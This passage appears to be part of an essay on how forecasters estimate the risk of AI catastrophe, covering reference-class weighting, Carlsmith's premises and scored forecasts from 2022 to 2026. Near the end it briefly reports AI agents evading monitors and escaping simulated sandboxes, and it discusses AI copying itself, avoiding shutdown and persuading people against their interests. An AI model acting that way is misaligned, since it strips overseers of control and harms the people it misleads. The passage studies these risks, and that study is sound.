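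Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists must defend claims about artificial intelligence, long historical patterns and continued exponential progress all at once. That is a fair demand of someone who calls the transformation inevitable, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent has less to prove. A machine could be dangerous without being intelligent in the sense that philosophers dispute, and without technology as a whole growing exponentially. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.12 percent must also justify being 99.88 percent confident that no such catastrophe will happen this century, and the lack of a precedent isn't enough by itself.

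### When a difference is a good reason to set a precedent aside

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The record supported him, since experiments had always used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon realized that the future could differ if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, because the reaction would then keep itself going. He suspected the wrong elements at first, but in 1939 he and other physicists found that uranium released enough neutrons.

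Szilard was right to set Rutherford's precedent aside, even though he had none of his own. He named a mechanism that would change the outcome, as Bartha's test for analogies also requires. He described it before he knew whether any element behaved that way, which gave experimenters something specific to look for. If they had found that no element did, he would have been wrong.

A difference is more convincing if a person named it before knowing which side the precedent favored, because any two cases differ in many ways. Suppose AI differs from an earlier technology in 20 ways that have no bearing on danger, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of looking important. The chance that at least one will look important is 88 percent, so a person who searches for a difference only after meeting an unwelcome precedent will usually find one. It also helps to ask whether that person would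 accept the same difference if it favored the other side.

Yudkowsky's feedback loop does reasonably well by this standard. He described a specific mechanism, an AI improving the process that improves it, long before anyone could test it. In December 2008 he and Hanson discussed what the idea rules out. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't expect an AI to improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop, or programmers to be able to push one smoothly past the smartest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. Several years of steady progress beyond the best human researchers would therefore count against his idea. But the idea is compatible with almost any pace of progress before an AI understands how to design AI, so slow progress up to that point proves little. The separate claim that a superintelligence would get around every safeguard does worse by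 this standard because it doesn't include a mechanism.

The same standard applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, although it far surpasses them at chess. They too name a mechanism, arguing that extra computation wins chess games, but that much of what decides an election is unpredictable and trained teams with simple tools already come close to the limit of accuracy. A clear and lasting lead for AI would count against the prediction. The argument is weakest on this limit, which they say can move as data and training improve, perhaps with help from AI. They also count people's tools as part of human ability. To keep the prediction testable, they would have to say beforehand how large a lead would be meaningful and which AI tools the human team may use.

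## How weighting the precedents produces 0.1 percent or 20 percent

Unless someone can show that no precedent fits AI, or that only one does, they have to decide how much weight to give each. Different weights can produce an estimate of 20 percent or 0.12 percent from the same history. The calculations below illustrate how this can happen, but they do not reconstruct how anyone in the 2023 study reached an estimate.

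### Mixing two reference classes

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI belongs to one of two reference classes. The species class contains the arrivals of a more intelligent species, which often ended badly for the animals already there. The technology class contains new inventions, none of which has caused a global catastrophe. If *w* is the probability that the species class is the right one, then

estimate = *w* × (risk in the species class) + (1 − *w*) × (risk in the technology class).

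Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent if AI is like a new species and roughly zero if it is like earlier technologies. Someone who gives the species comparison a weight of 40 percent would put the risk at 20 percent. To arrive at the optimists' median of 0.12 percent, a person would have to give it a weight of only 0.24 percent, which means being 99.76 percent sure that the comparison does not apply.

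That is a lot of confidence to place in a choice between analogies. Wesley, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, wrote that the conflict between reference classes "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

An optimist can also reach a low estimate by taking the species comparison seriously and putting the risk within it much lower.

| Risk if the species class is right | Weight that gives 20% | Weight that gives 0.12% |
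|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.24% |
| 25% | 80% | 0.48% |
| 10% | Impossible | 1.2% |
| 1% | Impossible | 12% |
| 0.3% | Impossible | 40% |

Two people could therefore agree on a weight of 40 percent and still reach estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. The 50 percent is only a guess. The share of large mammals that died out differed greatly between continents, and a forecaster who counted every animal species would get a far lower share. None of these shares is the probability that humans would die out.

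The risk in the technology class also matters, at least for low estimates. Laplace's rule of succession gives a risk of 0.1 percent after about 1,000 harmless inventions. Someone who uses that figure and estimates the overall risk at 0.12 percent is giving the species class a weight of only about one in 2,500.

AI experts already argue about something close to *w*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, describes two camps of experts. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and considers the risk low, while the other sees it as an agent that people can't control and considers the risk high.

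New evidence can change the weight. If METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about, the median optimist would put the risk at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With a risk of 50 percent in the species class, that means raising *w* from 0.2 to 2 percent, as if the finding were about ten times as likely if the species comparison holds as if it doesn't. The same evidence would raise a weight of 40 percent to about 87 percent, and the estimate from 20 to about 43 percent. But some concerned participants said the finding would make them slightly less worried because it would show that testers could catch such abilities in time, so evidence can make a class more plausible while lowering the risk within it.

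### Survival or catastrophe as the default

Teshi, who was one of the concerned, noticed that the two groups divided the question into steps in opposite ways. Optimists tended to list the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. The concerned listed the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure" reasoning.

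Flint, an optimist, thought extinction would require a complex chain of events with some of the worst possible outcomes at every step. Wesley told another optimist, Blake, that the future could go in many ways and that very few of them left humans alive. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* likewise objected that a 5 percent estimate meant being 95 percent confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070. This reader expected catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it.

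The effect on the result is large. The table assumes five events that are independent of each other.

| What the outcome requires | Chance of each event | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires five failures | 25% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe requires five failures | 72.5% | 20% |
| Survival requires five safeguards to hold | 95.6% | 20% |
| Survival requires five safeguards to hold | 75% | 76% |

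In both the top and bottom rows, each of the five things has a 25 percent chance of going wrong. The risk is 0.1 percent if all five must go wrong and 76 percent if any one failure is enough. Airliners have backup systems, so a crash usually takes several failures, but one mix-up between units destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. AI is closer to the airliner if one safeguard can make up for the failure of another, and choosing a default doesn't show whether it can.

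### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to work through the steps. It covers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

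Others later made their own estimates for the same premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected estimates from superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares gave quick figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Soares |
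|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
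| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were less optimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first three figures multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. But their last three multiply to only 0.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for Carlsmith and 90 percent for Soares. Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics. If the superforecasters had given it his 95 percent, the product of all six of their figures would still have been 0.5 percent.

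Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could contain AI systems that had started to do harm. Even with the question divided into steps, Carlsmith and Soares still had to choose between past cases. Carlsmith expected serious failures to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, noting that nuclear accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power and that countries had mostly avoided human cloning. Soares replied that Covid was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he did not expect it to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith answered that people had reacted strongly to much smaller disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

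Carlsmith was unsure of his own numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave estimates from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He had a general sense that visions of the future this specific are usually wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

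### When multiplying the steps misleads

Yudkowsky named one error in multiplying the probabilities of successive steps the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, lists its three parts. People don't raise their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier steps happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities for each step, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

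The failure to raise later estimates can account for the whole gap between the two groups. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of five steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a chance of one in 30. Averaged over both possibilities, every step has a 25 percent chance. Someone who multiplies these averages gets 0.1 percent. The correct answer is

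0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × (1/30)⁵ ≈ 15%.

The steps tend to happen together because they share a cause. A forecaster who learns that the first step has happened should raise their estimate of the chance of the second from 25 to about 81 percent.

The superforecasters' results may contain some of this error. When they estimated the probability of all six premises together, their median was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This is only weak evidence, because the median on each premise can come from a different forecaster, so the medians need not multiply to the group's overall figure. Their median for the fifth premise was 5 percent, which a preference for moderate numbers does not explain. They seem to have been very confident that people could recover even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.

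Harms discusses a recent estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that shows why other routes to catastrophe matter. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that no near miss leads people to shut them down, and 80 percent that the AI can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6 percent. But the blogger separately put the risk from people misusing AI at 8 percent, about three times the risk from the five-step route.

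Soares criticized Carlsmith for preferring moderate probabilities. If a person gives each step about even odds, *n* steps produce an answer near 1 in 2^*n*, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Soares suspected that this effect had largely determined Carlsmith's 5 percent. Carlsmith had also gotten about 5 percent from a version with three premises, though he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

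Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. Nobody should expect to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the argument about AI needed at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do it.

Multiplying can exaggerate the danger just as easily. Harms gives the example of someone who splits the next century into years and assigns a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each. That sounds cautious for any one year, but it implies a 63 percent chance of dying by the end of the century. Soares offered an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Multiplying chances of 50, 75 and 60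 percent, which he did not present as his own, gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith doubted that survival needs all three conditions. If humanity had an even chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its overall chance would be about 61 percent.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

A forecaster can consult several reference classes instead of working through steps, weighting each class by how relevant it seems and then adjusting for what is special about the case. People choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city do this when they consider online ratings, a friend's advice and how much they usually like that kind of food, then change their plans if something has just affected their sense of taste.

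The result depends on how the forecaster combines the classes. The two-class formula averages probabilities, but forecasters often average odds, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). With a weight of *w* on the first class,

combined odds = (first odds)^*w* × (second odds)^(1−*w*).

Suppose the risk is 50 percent in the species class and 0.001 percent in the technology class, with a weight of 40 percent on the species class. Averaging the probabilities gives

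0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0.001% ≈ 20%.

The odds are 1 and about 0.00001, so averaging the odds gives

1^0.4 × 0.00001^0.6 = 0.001,

or a probability of about 0.1 percent. Two people with the same classes, risks and weights would end up about as far apart as the two groups in the 2023 study.

For less extreme numbers, the choice of averaging method hardly matters. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the odds of two participants' forecasts, 15 percent and 31.5 percent, and got 22.2 percent. A simple average would be 23.3 percent. The results differ greatly when one figure is very close to zero. If the technology class had a risk of exactly zero, averaging odds would make the combined risk zero no matter how little weight that class had.

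Averaging odds can be a reasonable way to pool forecasters' opinions, because someone who gives 0.001 percent may know something the others don't. It is the wrong method when the question is which class AI belongs to. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to board a safe plane or one that crashes half the time. The risk is about 25 percent, and making the safe plane even safer barely changes it. If the passenger averaged the odds, the estimate would fall toward zero as the safe plane became safer.

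Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, because it assumes that exactly one class of precedents is right. AI might resemble electricity in how firms adopt it and a new species in how it behaves in a laboratory. The risk would then depend on how the two processes interact, and could be higher or lower than both classes' figures.

### Where the weights come from

Counting classes is a poor way to set the weights. If an optimist lists electricity, computers, the internet, aircraft and new species as five classes and weights them equally, the species class gets 20 percent. Merging the four technologies into one class would raise that to 50 percent. An optimist who set weights by counting would need more than 400 classes to bring the species class down to 0.24 percent, and most of them would overlap.

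Weighting precedents by relevance is more sensible, but deciding which are relevant requires a judgment about causes. David Manheim worries in *Multitudinous outside views* that if the choice of outside view is subjective, forecasting may be "inside-views all the way down". One reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem of choosing between reference classes. Another pointed out that the set of possible classes has no clear limit, so people mostly weigh the few that come to mind.

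Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but are probably not the answer. For example, neither all stocks nor all car makers are a good reference class for predicting Tesla's share price six months ahead. A forecaster who models the price as a random walk needs past data on how much prices vary, and the choice of class matters much less. In forecasting tournaments, Manheim took his estimates from stock option prices and easily beat superforecasters who had built their own models from past prices. Forecasters have no well-tested models of AI catastrophe like those in finance.

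In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggests that much depends on how heavily people weigh considerations they all know about, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing, even if they can't fully explain it in writing. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' 1 percent seriously, but Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward it because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is much less proven.

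## How forecasts based on each view have fared since 2022

Carlsmith hesitated to adopt the superforecasters' estimate partly because they had little track record on questions about the distant future. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but people with each view of history also predicted what AI would do by the mid-2020s, and anyone can now check those predictions.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

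The largest collection of such predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts in several rounds and could win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

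Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the forecasts about AI. Their post on AI risk gives these medians, counting a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction:

| What AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

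The organizers couldn't check answers about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. These results are weak evidence for the low estimates, because superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at guessing the views of other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

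The two groups also expected AI to develop at different speeds. The organizers asked when a single system could pass a two-hour conversation test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn an old video game from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046, according to Hadshar.

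Forecasts of "AGI" depended heavily on the definition. Superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world as much. AI experts gave 46 percent on the first question and 20 percent on the second, even though the second allowed twenty more years. The clearest tests of these forecasters are therefore events whose outcomes are hard to dispute.

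### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
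| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. People inside the field were surprised too. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one of the company's researchers recalls that in 2021 an adviser asked for a forecast of AI's score on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. The researcher guessed 30 percent and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

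Some computing forecasts failed even sooner. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range when the summary appeared, and their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the true ratio could be much closer to the roughly 3 to 1 that a single result provides.

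The assumption that the world changes slowly did much better outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, the typical forecaster did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule benefited from the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen.

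As groups, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the tournament. Individual forecasters' accuracy had almost no connection with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores provide no evidence about whether to believe those who were worried about AI or those who were not.

### Later expert forecasts

In 2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members already knew how badly earlier forecasters had underestimated AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The institute collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

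In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to a more general form of the hypothesis, and that another proof of the general form, done without AI, was announced the same day. Mathematicians may therefore have been close to solving it anyway, but AI had still reached the level the experts were asked about.

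The event's early arrival doesn't make a forecast of a 60 percent chance by 2040 wrong. But if the experts had thought the event equally likely in every year, they would have given it only about a 7 percent chance of happening by November 2026. Most of them presumably expected AI to improve over time, and if so, they would have given it an even lower chance.

AI systems nearly reached a second forecast while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers. METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In April 2026 the longest task that any model could complete 80 percent of the time was about 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected that length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster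 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same survey asked panelists to compare AI with earlier technologies. They estimated the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 would match each level of the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by importance.

| Level | Precedent on the scale | Experts | Superforecasters |
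|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Most of the remaining probability went to lower levels. The panel gave more probability to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use than to any other, but it also gave about a one in three chance to something at least as important as farming. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, with a median of 2047 against 2050.

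Those AGI dates are partly predictions about other people's opinions, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute had to revise an early LEAP result after confusion over a similar question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Although the panelists expected a larger effect, nearly 70 percent of the superforecasters and 57.5 percent of the experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. A person can come to see AI as less like electricity and more like the rise of humans, and still expect people to benefit.

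### Kokotajlo's forecasts and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo made much bolder predictions in his essay *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, models that improve their answers by reasoning in steps, and American limits on exports of AI chips. He also predicted, incorrectly, that AI propaganda would become so effective that the internet would split into separate zones, each with its own censorship and version of events.

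AI as Normal Technology calls the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says the social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the latter point in a podcast discussion with one of the newsletter's two writers. One essay by one forecaster is little evidence of how well people who fear catastrophe predict in general. But the pattern matters for the main dispute, because forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and how companies, governments and the public will respond.

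Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster technological progress than occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that most of the qualitative ones were on track, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, but that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, AI would reach this point after about 35 months, around March 2028.

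An error of a year is fairly small for a forecast of such rapid change, and much smaller than expecting olympiad gold ten years too late. But the steady part of the scenario was always easier to predict. The scenario's main claim is that progress will speed up sharply once AI takes over AI research, which doesn't happen in the scenario until 2027.

AI 2027 may have been wrong again about how companies behave. In late 2027 of its scenario, the leading American company faces its main decision about whether to slow down, after evidence that its AI is working against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in the autumn of 2026. Those delays were short and neither followed a disaster, so they are only weak evidence of how companies would act if stopping became expensive.

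### Whether AI can beat trained forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Recent studies are relevant to both predictions.

When they wrote this in 2025, the first prediction looked safe. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has compared a team of AI programs (bots) with a team of its best human forecasters (pros) since 2024. The two teams predict the same future events, so the bots can't look up the answers, and they can't see the pros' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

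100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ pros' probability).

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
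| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the pros did. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3 percent less, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* says that the spring comparison used only 99 questions and could not rule out a small lead for the bots. The best individual people still have an advantage, though. In the summer, pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

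The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July 2026 from the institute's own test. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new AI models with forecasts people made in 2024. The objection is reasonable because people now have better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made human forecasters 24 to 28 percent more accurate. The review had also warned that earlier claims of parity often came from testing models on events that were already over, when the models may have had access to the answers. The Metaculus tournaments avoid both problems and now show nearly the same result.

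In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a company whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If every bet were perfectly fair, a trader would have about a one in 57,000 chance of doing this by luck. The result still isn't conclusive, because prediction markets have a great many traders and we hear only about the spectacular winners. Beating the average trader is also easier than beating a trained team.

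In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close. He works with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so each has an interest in how models and people compare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, since a tie is not a meaningful lead for AI, but by a much smaller margin than it would have in 2025. Their reasoning implies that the bots' scores should now level off, because trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. If the scores instead keep rising well above zero through 2027, that would be good evidence that people were not near the limit.

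There is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct quiz answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who was also paid for success, tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money, which is a small example of getting people to act against their own interests. However, the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers had only a few dollars at stake, not their votes or savings. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialized.

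### The questions due in 2030

The 2023 study of the two groups listed events that could show who was right. Its strongest question about the period before 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, about 5 percent.

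The effect is so small partly because the optimists hardly expected the event to happen. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the optimists gave it about a 1 percent chance. Their estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold if the event happened, but would barely change if it didn't.

More generally, a consistent person's estimate is already the average of what they would believe if an event happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Two people who agree on the chance of the event therefore can't expect the outcome to bring their estimates closer on average. They can expect the gap to shrink only if they also disagree about that chance.

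Suppose a concerned person thinks the finding is 40 percent likely and would put the risk at 23 percent after a yes and 18 percent after a no, so their estimate today is 20 percent. The optimist would say 1 percent after a yes and about 0.09 percent after a no. If the true chance of the finding is 20 percent, the average gap between them falls from 19.9 to 18.7 points, or about 6 percent. The gap narrows to 17.9 points after a no but widens to 22 after a yes, because the alarming news raises the concerned person's estimate more than the optimist's.

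In 2026, METR found ways for OpenAI's agents to avoid the company's monitoring, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes had become better at getting past a monitor. These findings are partly relevant, but avoiding a monitor is different from avoiding shutdown, and the findings alone don't show whether a model could copy itself and get the money or computers to keep running.

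Participants estimated that learning whether AI had solved new mathematical problems would leave the two groups slightly further apart. That is plausible if the concerned group sees such a result as a step toward dangerous abilities and the optimists see it as another use for a tool. The Riemann proof would count as a new problem solved by AI if AI may work with a mathematician, but not if it has to work alone. Researchers would have to ask the same participants again to find out whether the proof has changed their estimates.

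The concerned group would also learn a good deal from whether two major powers officially declare war on each other and fight for at least a year before 2030. Karger suggests that they would expect such a war to bring a rush of military spending on AI. The questions most informative to them were about alignment research, while those most informative to the optimists were about deadly technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Much of the evidence that arrives by 2030 may therefore change only one group's views.

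### Speed and extinction

The record since 2022 is a good reason to distrust low estimates of risk that depend on AI improving slowly. Forecasters who started from the usual pace of change were close to right about many other subjects but badly wrong about AI. This affects only part of the optimists' case, because in the 2023 study they already gave a 90 percent chance of very capable AI by 2100, and much of their confidence came from what they expected to happen afterwards. The slow spread of AI into ordinary work gives those expectations some support.

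The tournament also shows roughly how much a mistake about timing would matter. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070, up from the same people's median of 0.225 percent without that assumption. AI experts went from 2 to 6 percent. So if the superforecasters were completely wrong about whether AGI would arrive by 2070, their own estimate would rise about fourfold but remain far below the concerned group's 20 percent.

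Humanity's survival since 2022 is even weaker evidence about who is right. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, and the AI experts had put it at 0.02 percent. Both groups expected humanity to survive this long, so its survival doesn't support either group's estimate for 2100 over the other's.
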